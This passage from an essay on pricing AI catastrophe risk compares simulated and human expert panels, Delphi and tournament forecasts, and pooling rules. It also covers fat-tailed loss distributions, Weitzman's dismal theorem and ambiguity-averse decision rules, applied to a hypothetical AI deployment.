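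For the simulated panel, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional profiles, such as a specialist who breaks into companies' networks to test their defences. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower, so the two panels could agree on the probabilities and still reach very different totals. If the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage per attack were each 50% lower, the expected loss would be only one-eighth as large.

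The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, perhaps because five profiles of one model are not five independent people. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, even though the team had told them that it could do everything the weaker one could. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve their answers.

Nobody has observed the true values, so we cannot tell which panel was closer to them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses SaferAI's human panel for comparison, instead checks whether simulated experts respond sensibly to relevant evidence, predict quantities that people can verify, and agree with human experts. In similar tests by SaferAI, simulated experts adjusted their estimates appropriately when the team changed the attackers' skill or the strength of the defences, and they closely matched one of two groups of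 human experts. Such tests can reveal a bad estimator, but passing them does not prove that an estimator is calibrated, because humans and AI systems trained on human writing may share the same mistakes.

SaferAI's test of a baseline reviewer has a similar weakness. He caught all three falsified probabilities in a set of twelve. If he objected to no others, he probably wasn't just lucky, since someone choosing three figures at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of picking exactly those three. But three catches are weak evidence of what share of false figures he would catch in the long run, because a reviewer who catches only half of them would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The result also depends on how wrong the false figures were, and it comes from one person judging attacks without AI, which specialists have seen many times. Nobody has that much experience with AI-assisted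 attacks, and the team relied on a single expert to look for implausible values among all the simulated estimates of AI uplift.

In a comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's method, one reader argued that experts would give better estimates if researchers skipped the detailed questions, described an AI system's abilities and asked directly for the yearly risk. Krys, a member of the SaferAI team, replied that in the team's experience experts do better with narrower questions. Analysts could randomly split a panel and ask each half one kind of question. This would show how far the answers differ, but only real outcomes could show which half was right.

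### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with a much larger panel and much broader questions. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems.

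For each risk, panel members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

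| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

With business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. Combining these figures as if the risks were independent would be wrong, because the same event could count under several overlapping categories. Doing so for 18 risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability.

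Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys like theirs may be unusually concerned about the risks. Only 163 (20%) of the 826 people whose invitations they could track completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, for which the response rate is unknown. If the tracked respondents put a risk at 21% on average and everyone who declined would have said 5%, the average for all 826 would be about 8%. Nobody knows what the people who declined would have said. Dropouts are a smaller worry, since 79% of the 272 participants finished all three rounds.

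The wording probably mattered as well. Someone who had no idea how bad a risk was and spread the points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%. That is close to the panel's highest figures, although its answers varied from one risk to another. The definition also covers very different events, from a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, to a global collapse of democracy that could affect billions of people for generations. One panel member asked whether to count all the harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it, and only the second measures uplift. Panel members could also imagine quite different policies under "pragmatic" mitigation, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% can't be attributed to any particular policy.

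For these reasons the study is more useful for comparing risks than for pricing them. Even the comparison is rough, because the 95% intervals for the risks at the top of the table overlap heavily. A developer could not use the 21.5% figure in the calculation for the invented deployment, because it covers five years and every AI system in the world, and its financial threshold is a tenth of the trillion-dollar loss in the invented catastrophe.

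### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments tend to produce much lower numbers. The best known on this subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated threats to humanity up to 2100. Participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for good arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

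Organisers can't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for long-range forecasts they rewarded participants partly for how well they predicted other people's forecasts. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it also rewards them for anticipating a consensus, even if the consensus is wrong.

Saeri and colleagues cite estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, far below their own panel's estimates. Part of the gap exists because the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, while the panel's required one million. They also acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that their panel had no record of accurate predictions.

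A narrower question can reduce the ambiguity. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At 1.5% a year, the chance over five years would be about 7%. The Delphi panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, but that category is broader because it includes attacks on computers and counts financial losses.

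In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions. Superforecasters had on average given about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several benchmarks. The experts did somewhat better on these AI questions, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants with better short-range scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so the scoring gives little reason to prefer either 3% or 0.4%.

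### Combining estimates that disagree

Saeri and colleagues reported averages, while the tournament and biorisk figures are medians. When experts disagree by factors of a hundred or more, using an average instead of a median can change the estimate as much as choosing different experts.

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. An analyst could combine these estimates using the arithmetic mean, the median, or the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% becomes 0.25. For the third method, the analyst multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

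| Rule | Pooled probability | Expected loss per year | Without the 20% expert | If the lowest estimate were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2% | $52bn | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Median | 1% | $10bn | 0.55% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.7% | $7bn | 0.27% | 0.27% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right. Someone who picked one of the five at random and trusted that person completely would face a 5.2% chance of catastrophe. SaferAI's simulation similarly draws one expert at a time with equal weight. The mean also fits the calculation of expected loss, because averaging the experts' expected losses gives the same $52 billion. But the highest estimate accounts for four of the 5.2 percentage points, so a single careless or alarmist expert can determine the result.

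The median protects against that, because it would still be 1% if the most worried expert said 90% instead of 20%. But it would also stay at 1% if that expert had excellent evidence for the 90%, and a decision-maker who cares about rare disasters may not want a rule that discards a minority's warnings.

The geometric mean of odds treats the gap between 0.01% and 0.1% as about as large as the gap between 1% and 10%, which suits estimates that tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. If a test result doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds also double, so the analyst can update before or after pooling and get the same result. However, the method is sensitive to very low estimates. Lowering the smallest estimate from 0.01% to 0.0001% cuts the pooled figure by more than half, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

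The arithmetic mean is the best starting point for calculating an expected loss when experts hold competing, credible views of how a catastrophe could happen. The geometric mean is more attractive when they share the same evidence and differ mainly because of error. Analysts rarely know which case applies, so they should choose the averaging rule before they see the answers and publish the individual estimates. Decision-makers can then see that the same five estimates give an expected loss of $7 billion or $52 billion, depending on the rule.

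### From frequent events to unprecedented ones

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. The argument for trusting well-calibrated people on catastrophes is that some of their habits should carry over, such as looking for base rates, considering the opposite view and giving wide ranges when they are unsure.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates are unreliable because they lack a reference class, meaning a group of similar past events to start from. Past coin tosses are a reliable guide to the next one. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which is close enough for an insurer. In geopolitics, a country's departure from the euro could be treated as unique or as one case of something broader. The choice is wider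 still for an AI catastrophe. Starting from the record of new technologies, none of which has ended civilisation, will give a low number, while starting from what happened to animal species when humans arrived may give a high one. Being good at forecasting elections does not help a forecaster choose between these starting points.

It would also take far too long to correct a mistaken probability by waiting for outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated catastrophes a 1% chance and another gives each of them 0.1%. The chance that none happens is 37% under the first forecast and 90% under the second, so even 100 separate tests with no catastrophe would favour the second by a factor of only about 2.5.

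The objection is weaker for the parts of a forecast that people can check within a few years. Forecasters can build a record on how many criminal groups use AI, how often their attacks succeed and when a system will pass a given benchmark. Even here, the tournament's scores are a reason for caution, because people who were good at predicting world events badly underestimated AI. But the next panel can use those scores to see which way the last one erred. Forecasters can't correct their estimates this way for the step from a capable AI system to a societal catastrophe, and in the invented deployment that step accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty in the price.

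## What happens to the expected loss when extreme outcomes dominate?

Even if forecasters agreed on how often AI incidents would happen, they would still need to know how much damage each one could do. The calculation for the invented criminal groups used a single average of $5 million per successful attack. An average like this is reliable when the worst losses are only a few times larger than ordinary ones, but when one loss can exceed all the others combined, the average depends mainly on events so rare that past data may not include any.

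### Thin and fat tails

A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of an extreme outcome falls at least exponentially as the outcome grows. Adult height is an example, since nobody is twice the average height. In a fat tail, the probability falls more slowly. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) compares a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a fat-tailed distribution that has a tail index of 3. The normal distribution produces an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean 0.13% of the time. The fat-tailed distribution does so 1.5% of the time, more than ten times as often.

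Economists define fat tails differently. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat if it falls more slowly than exponentially. Conte and Kelly reserve the term for tails that eventually follow a power law, in which doubling the loss always divides its probability by about the same number. The lognormal distribution, a common model of insurance losses, is fat-tailed only under Weitzman's definition. Its mean is always finite, so a fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite.

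The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss m and a tail index α, and the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

To find the mean, add the minimum loss to the area under this curve from m upward. That area is m ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The total is

Mean loss = α ÷ (α − 1) × m

| Tail index | Chance that a loss exceeds 100 times the minimum | Mean loss, as a multiple of the minimum |
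|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 158 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 1 in 40 | Infinite |

The infinite mean comes from adding up ever larger and rarer losses. At an index of 1, a loss ten times as large is one-tenth as likely, so losses between $10 million and $100 million add as much to the mean as losses between $1 million and $10 million. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. At an index of 1.5, each range adds about a third as much as the one before it, so the total is finite. At 0.8, each range adds about 1.6 times as much as the one before it.

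In the invented deployment, the analysts gave the societal catastrophe a loss of exactly $1,000 billion. If that figure were the minimum and the losses had a tail index of 1.5, the average catastrophe would cost $3,000 billion. Even with the same probability of a catastrophe, the top of the range for the deployment's expected loss would rise from $1.11 billion to $3.11 billion a year, or to $11.11 billion with an index of 1.1.

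### Why the average of past losses misleads

Suppose cyber incidents cost at least $1 million each, and these costs have a tail index of 1.1. The mean cost is $11 million, but half of the incidents cost less than $1.9 million and 93% cost less than the mean. About one incident in 100 costs more than $66 million, and these incidents account for two-thirds of the mean. A record of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case its average will be far below the true mean. A single loss of several billion dollars would instead push the average far above it.

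A longer record helps little. In 10,000 incidents, only about one loss is expected to exceed $4.3 billion, but losses above that level still account for 43% of the mean. If the index is 0.8, the average never settles. Multiplying the number of incidents by 10,000 typically raises the average about tenfold, because a longer record is likely to contain a much larger worst loss.

The worst loss so far is also a poor guide to the next record. In a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, a loss that breaks the record is on average three times as large as the old record. Conte and Kelly use hurricanes to illustrate the difference between thin and fat tails. Patricia, the most intense hurricane they list, beat the previous record for low central pressure by only 1.1%, as one would expect from a thin tail. But Katrina's damage, adjusted for changes over time, was 10% higher than that of the second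 most damaging hurricane since 1980, whose damage was 44% higher than the third's.

A bell curve fitted to American hurricane damage predicted that only 1% of storms would cost more than $31.1 billion, but three of 71 (about 4%) did. To estimate how likely such extreme losses are, statisticians usually choose a high threshold and fit the losses above it with a generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible curve that can have a thin or a fat tail. The threshold has to be high enough to keep ordinary losses from determining the fit, but low enough to leave sufficient data.

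Even a good fit may not show whether the mean is finite. With 100 losses above the threshold and an estimated index of 1.1, the 95% interval for the index runs from about 0.9 to 1.3. The mean could therefore be anywhere from four times the minimum loss to infinite.

### How a cap decides the answer

Conte and Kelly point out that real loss distributions must have upper bounds, so an infinite estimate of the expected loss just means that the data contain few or no observations near the bound. Analysts can always obtain a finite mean by assuming a largest possible loss, but when the tail index is 1 or below, that assumption largely determines the mean they get.

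If c is the largest possible loss divided by the smallest, the mean loss at a tail index of 0.8 is very nearly 4 × (c^0.2 − 1) times the smallest loss. That is about 59 times the smallest loss when c is a million, and about 248 times when c is a billion.

| Tail index | Mean if no loss exceeds a million times the minimum | Mean if no loss exceeds a billion times the minimum | Mean with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
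| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 11 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 20.7 | Infinite |
| 0.8 | 59 | 248 | Infinite |

For incidents that cost at least $1 million, the first cap is $1 trillion and the second is $1,000 trillion, about ten times the world's yearly output. A record whose largest loss was $10 billion would fit either cap almost equally well, yet the average loss would be $59 million under the first cap and $248 million under the second. Under the first cap, only about one incident in 12,000 costs more than $100 billion, but these incidents account for 39% of the average.

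The table assumes that losses above the cap cannot happen. If events that severe can happen but the cap is all there is to lose, each one counts as a loss equal to the cap. The means at an index of 0.8 then rise to 75 and 311 times the minimum loss.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) describes a practical test of whether the tail controls a decision. Suppose a building code considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and so bans construction within 100 metres of a fault. Planners can repeat the analysis with the cutoff lowered to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the safe distance soon stops changing, they can ignore still rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, no best distance exists. Nordhaus calls this "strong tail dominance", and uses "weak tail dominance" for cases where the answer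 settles only slowly. A developer could apply the same test to an AI deployment by adding ever rarer and larger losses.

### From measured tails to AI losses

Conte and Kelly report that American hurricane damage has infinite variance, which implies a tail index of 2 or below. The expected loss can still be finite, but the average of observed losses approaches it slowly. At an index of 1.5, halving the typical error in that average takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a thin tail.

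Cyber losses are harder to measure because victims often don't report them. If firms can hide a $1 million loss but not a $1 billion one, big losses will be overrepresented in public data, and the tail will look fatter than it is. A tail index estimated from the number of records stolen may also differ from one estimated from costs, since stealing twice as many records does not necessarily do twice as much damage.

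Suppose researchers had reliable data on cyberattacks costing between $1 million and $1 billion and found that the losses followed a power law with a tail index of 0.8. Insurers and developers would have good reason not to use the average of past losses as a forecast. But the finding would not show that the same power law continues up to $1 trillion, a thousand times the largest loss in the data. Network defences, backups or the limited number of vulnerable firms might stop losses from growing that large.

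It also would not show how AI changes the tail. If AI doubled the number of attacks without changing their sizes, the expected yearly loss would double and the index would stay at 0.8. If AI instead let one attack spread through thousands of firms that share a model, the index could fall. A fall from 1.5 to 1.1 would raise the mean from 3 to 11 times the minimum loss, even if attacks were no more frequent. An index for cyber losses also can't be used to estimate losses from an AI-assisted epidemic, which spreads and stops for different reasons.

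Shared dependence can also make total losses far more variable than individual losses suggest. Conte and Kelly cite work by Kousky and Cooke on small correlations between natural disasters, which are easy to overlook but matter more when an insurer adds up its losses. For example, if 10,000 firms have equally variable losses and the correlation between any two firms' losses is 0.01, the standard deviation of their total loss is about ten times what it would be if the losses were independent.

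### What bounded estimates leave out

SaferAI's cyber models do not use power laws. Murray and colleagues instead fit a three-point curve, called a PERT distribution, to quantities such as damage per attack. The curve reflects only how unsure experts are about the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates total risk when losses have a fat tail, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

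For example, suppose attacks cost at least $2 million each and their costs have a tail index of 1.1, so the true average is $22 million. An expert who has seen many ordinary attacks gives a lower limit of $2 million, a most likely value of $5 million and an upper limit of $20 million. The upper limit looks generous because 92% of attacks cost less. Yet the PERT mean is (2 + 4 × 5 + 20) ÷ 6, or $7 million, less than a third of the true average. Asking more experts would not help if they all had the same kind of experience.

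If the expert had properly accounted for rare, enormous attacks, the curve could have been centred on $22 million, and the expected loss would have been right. Even then, the model would not give the probability of a $10 billion attack. An insurer or government deciding how large a disaster it could survive would need that probability as well as the expected loss.

When the tail index is uncertain, an unlikely but very heavy tail can have the most influence on the price. Suppose an analyst assigns a 45% probability to an index of 1.5, 45% to 1.1 and 10% to 0.8. If losses cannot exceed a million times the minimum, the overall mean is 11 times the minimum loss, and the 0.8 case accounts for more than half of it. Raising the limit to a billion times the minimum increases the mean to about 31 times the minimum loss, and the 0.8 case then accounts for about four-fifths.

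### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that this kind of uncertainty can create a fat tail even where the underlying process has a thin one. The theorem uses consumption, C, which is everything people use and enjoy after subtracting the damage from a catastrophe, with today's level set at 1. It also uses marginal utility, the extra well-being from a little more consumption. The standard formula for marginal utility is C^−η, where η measures aversion to risk. When η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much.

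The argument has four steps:

1. Future consumption varies around a known average, but nobody knows how widely. A number called the scale parameter sets the spread. In Weitzman's climate example, it stands roughly for how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases.
2. People learn about the spread from a finite number of observations. The evidence can make a very wide spread unlikely, but it cannot rule one out.
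3. To make a forecast, people must average over all the spreads that remain possible. If the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve for any given spread, the average follows a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails.
4. Expected marginal utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra dollar in it. As the logarithm of consumption falls, that value grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power. Far enough into the tail the growth wins, and the total is infinite.

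The difference in step 3 doesn't show up in ordinary data but is very large in the tail. An outcome more than five standard deviations below the average occurs about 1 time in 3.5 million under a bell curve, but about 1 time in 3,700 under a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which is roughly what ten observations would support.

Step 4 depends on much more extreme outcomes. If η is 2 and the tail's density falls as the eleventh power, the product of probability and marginal utility starts to grow only once consumption has dropped to about 0.4% of today's level. The product is tiny at that point, so consumption would have to fall further still before these outcomes dominated the total. The infinity therefore comes from conditions in which hardly anyone could survive, not from recessions or even world wars.

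More data makes the tail thinner but never turns the power law into an exponential. Weitzman stresses that the result depends on the order in which the limits are taken. If the floor on consumption is fixed, enough data will make it irrelevant, but for any fixed amount of data, a low enough floor will dominate the calculation.

Infinite expected marginal utility means that society would give up an enormous amount today for the first small unit of guaranteed future consumption, but not necessarily everything. If people could store 1% of today's consumption so that it would survive any disaster, future consumption could never fall below that level, and with η at 2 an extra dollar could never be worth more than 10,000 times its value today. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, attributes this objection to several economists but doubts that such a guaranteed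 transfer exists. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't rule it out, and if it thins the tail too little, the total amount worth paying can still be infinite.

### A bound on the value of civilisation

To obtain a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He linked this floor to λ, which measures how much consumption people would trade for a lower risk of death. A λ of 100 means someone would want about 1% more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Estimates for individuals are roughly this size, and with η at 2 they imply a floor of about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thought λ should be much higher for the end of civilisation. A λ of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%.

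The choice of λ has a large effect on willingness to pay. With η at 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to eliminate a probability q of a life-ending catastrophe is qλ ÷ (1 + qλ). If q is 0.5%, that share is 33% when λ is 100, 83% when λ is 1,000 and 98% when λ is 10,000. The result is now finite, but it depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

Other models are less sensitive to the assumed worst case. Conte and Kelly describe a study by Newbold and Daigneault in which society should pay 10% of consumption each year to eliminate climate change if consumption cannot fall below 0.5% of its current level, and 99% if it can fall to one ten-millionth of that level. The floor therefore has to be extremely low before it dominates the result. They also describe work by Costello and others in which raising the maximum possible warming from 20°C to 50°C leaves willingness to pay between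 3% and 5% of consumption. But that model assumes that 11°C of warming would cost only a fifth of the world's output, whereas Weitzman thought that 10°C to 20°C might destroy nearly everything, in which case a limit on temperature would offer little reassurance.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

Nordhaus objected first to the utility function. Suppose there is a tiny chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original formula, with η above 1, society should pay even if the chance is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic, because societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Treating extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad would avoid this result.

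He also argued that a fat tail is not enough to produce an infinite value. Weitzman had applied the power law to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail so fat that any positive aversion to risk produces an infinite value. If the power law applies to consumption itself, whether the value is infinite depends on how fat the tail is and how much people dislike risk.

To see which case fits history, Nordhaus examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the periods. For declines of more than about 15%, he estimated a tail index of 4.22, with a margin of error of 0.16. Using a round figure of 3 for the tail index, he calculated that η would have to be at least 4 for expected marginal utility to be infinite. But his formula uses the power in the probability density, which is one lower than the tail index,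 so the threshold should be 3. That is still above the value of 2 that Weitzman considered plausible.

The evidence is weaker for the worst disasters. For declines of more than 70%, Nordhaus's estimate of the index was only 2.36, with a margin of error of 0.75, so the index could be below 2. His periods also overlap, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. More importantly, the rest of the world could still trade with the countries that collapsed and send them aid. A global AI catastrophe might leave no unaffected countries to provide help, and the historical record contains no comparable event.

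Another objection is that the dismal theorem does not include the effects of policy. Even a risk with an enormous expected loss is irrelevant to a decision if none of the options would reduce it. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids too large for anyone to deflect. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know how much the release changes the tail, which may be very little if rival systems already carry the same risk.

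Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. But analysts who remove the infinity by changing the utility function, capping the damage or cutting off the tail still get a large number, and its size depends on the method they chose. He pointed out that Nordhaus's climate model used the same kind of utility function. If its results become absurd in extreme conditions, he argued, the model's ordinary policy advice also depends on a doubtful assumption about those conditions.

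Weitzman also argued that equal confidence in a fat and a thin tail does not justify a policy halfway between them. If two equally credible experts disagree about whether a house needs fire insurance against a total loss, the owner should not toss a coin, because one mistake costs far more than the other. The argument is persuasive when both experts have evidence, but less so when one has simply assumed a fatter tail, since anyone could then control the decision by imagining a worse disaster.

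In the earlier version, as quoted by Weitzman, Nordhaus had warned that people who accepted the theorem might "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over endless possible catastrophes. Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen risks were serious candidates, including "runaway computer systems". His original article had compared such risks by how much people know about them. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids using orbits and past collisions. For genetically modified crops, he thought natural selection gave some reason to expect that artificial genes would not take over wild populations. Advanced AI has neither a long record nor an equally well-understood natural limit, so by this standard it belongs with the risks for which the tail matters most, although the comparison does not provide a tail index.

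### What depends on data and what depends on values

The expected loss under a Pareto (power-law) distribution does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. It is infinite if the index is 1 or below and losses have no upper limit. Data on past losses can help determine the index within the range of those losses, but the upper limit has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how many firms an attack could reach or how much wealth exists to destroy.

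Millner separates the dismal theorem into two earlier results. The statistical result, which he credits to Schwarz, is that uncertainty about a distribution's scale parameter (its spread) produces a power-law tail. This holds whatever the utility function, but it depends on the prior chosen for the scale parameter as well as on the data. Weitzman chose a fat-tailed prior. Millner notes that another standard method, which uses a different criterion to pick the least informative distribution, gives a thin tail from the same observations.

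A fat enough tail makes expected marginal utility infinite, as Geweke showed for some distributions. This result depends on how the utility function treats consumption near zero. Millner shows that a slightly more general function, under which an extra dollar has a large but finite value to someone with nothing, gives finite answers for the same fat-tailed risks. If a society simply counted lost consumption, its expected loss could not be infinite, because nobody can lose more than 100% of what they have.

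Surveys of what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe may not settle which utility function a society should use. Millner shows that under some methods of combining preferences, society can value a catastrophe as infinitely bad even if no individual does. The most risk-averse people can determine the result even if they are a vanishingly small share of the population. Similarly, the most worried of the five experts accounted for most of their average probability, but here people could agree on every probability and still disagree about the price.

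## How can one choose when no single probability is defensible?

The analysts put the yearly probability of a societal catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Open release of the hypothetical system is a net benefit at the low end of that range and a net cost at the high end. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Most use a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and they differ in how much weight they give to the worst one.

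### Ellsberg's urns

The two urns that Gen Re used to describe AI insurance come from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). In the version in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), each urn holds 100 balls, all red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is undisclosed. A player picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but many prefer the known urn for either colour.

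No single probability can explain those choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from the known urn must think that black has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. The same reasoning puts red below 50%, yet the two chances must add up to 100%. Ellsberg described this behaviour as "deliberate and orderly", not a blunder, and thought that people in this position act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. Economists call the missing information about probabilities "ambiguity".

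The effect also appears outside urn experiments. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, describe an experiment with 90 pedestrians in Berkeley, California. On average, the pedestrians would pay about $41 for two opposite bets on the temperature in nearby San Francisco, but only $25 for the same bets on Istanbul.

In the urn example, the player can reasonably choose 50% because they know nothing that favours either colour. Tossing a coin to pick the colour also guarantees a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. But this reasoning works only because red and black are interchangeable, and a catastrophe and its absence are not. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) give a more realistic case in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*. They entered the details of a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk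 and got answers from 25% to 53%, even though there is abundant data on the illness.

The main argument for using one probability anyway comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain appealing conditions acts as if they assigned each event a single probability. Gilboa and Marinacci answer that the theorem gives people a reason to adopt a probability but doesn't help them find the right one. A developer who settled on 1 in 10,000 merely to be consistent would base a very large decision on an arbitrary number.

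### Decision rules for a set of probabilities

Suppose the developer has two alternatives to open release. It could restrict access to vetted customers, which would bring benefits of $0.5 billion a year and cut the probability of each of the three scenarios to a tenth. Or it could withhold the system, which would bring no benefits and no losses. If p is the yearly probability of a societal catastrophe under open release, the net values in billions of dollars a year are:

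Open release = 0.8 − 0.11 − 1,000p = 0.69 − 1,000p

Restricted access = 0.5 − 0.011 − 100p = 0.489 − 100p

Withholding = 0

| Option | Net value if p is 1 in 100,000 | Net value if p is 1 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | $0.68bn | −$0.31bn | $0.699bn |
| Restricted access | $0.488bn | $0.389bn | $0.192bn |
| Withholding | $0 | $0 | $0.68bn |

Restricted access is better than withholding at every probability in the range, so the developer can reject withholding without deciding how cautious to be. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a preference "objectively rational" when it holds under every probability being considered. No preference between open and restricted release meets that definition, because open release is better at the low end of the range and worse at the high end.

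The simplest rule is to pick a best guess, known as a prior, and choose the option with the highest expected value. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, open release is worth $0.59 billion a year and restricted access $0.479 billion, so the developer releases openly.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, maxmin expected utility, uses the whole set. For each option, the developer calculates the expected utility under every probability, keeps the lowest figure, and then picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, the value of an option f is

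V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over every probability P in the set

where u is utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. This accounts for Ellsberg's bets. If the unknown urn could contain no balls of the chosen colour, a bet on it has a lowest expected prize of $0, compared with $50 for the known urn. In the deployment, with utility measured in dollars, the lowest values are −$0.31 billion for open release, $0.389 billion for restricted access and zero for withholding, so the developer restricts access.

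A weighted version, called α-maxmin, also counts the best case. The developer multiplies the lowest value by a weight a and the highest by 1 − a, then adds the results. This gives 0.68 − 0.99a for open release and 0.488 − 0.099a for restricted access. Restricted access scores higher whenever a is above about 0.22, so even a developer who puts three-quarters of the weight on the best case would choose it.

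Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the developer treat some probabilities as more credible than others. The value of an option is

V(f) = sum of μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)])

where μ(P) is the weight on each probability and φ is a curve that expresses the developer's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected value. If it flattens as values rise, poor results count for more than equally large good ones.

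Suppose the developer puts 90% weight on a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 10% on 1 in 1,000. The weighted averages are $0.581 billion for open release and $0.478 billion for restricted access. A common choice for φ is −e^(−αx) ÷ α, where x is the expected value in billions and α measures aversion to ambiguity. When α is 1, open release is as good as a sure $0.52 billion and restricted access is as good as a sure $0.48 billion. When α is 2, open release falls to $0.44 billion while restricted access stays at about $0.48 billion, so the rule now favors restricted access. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin.

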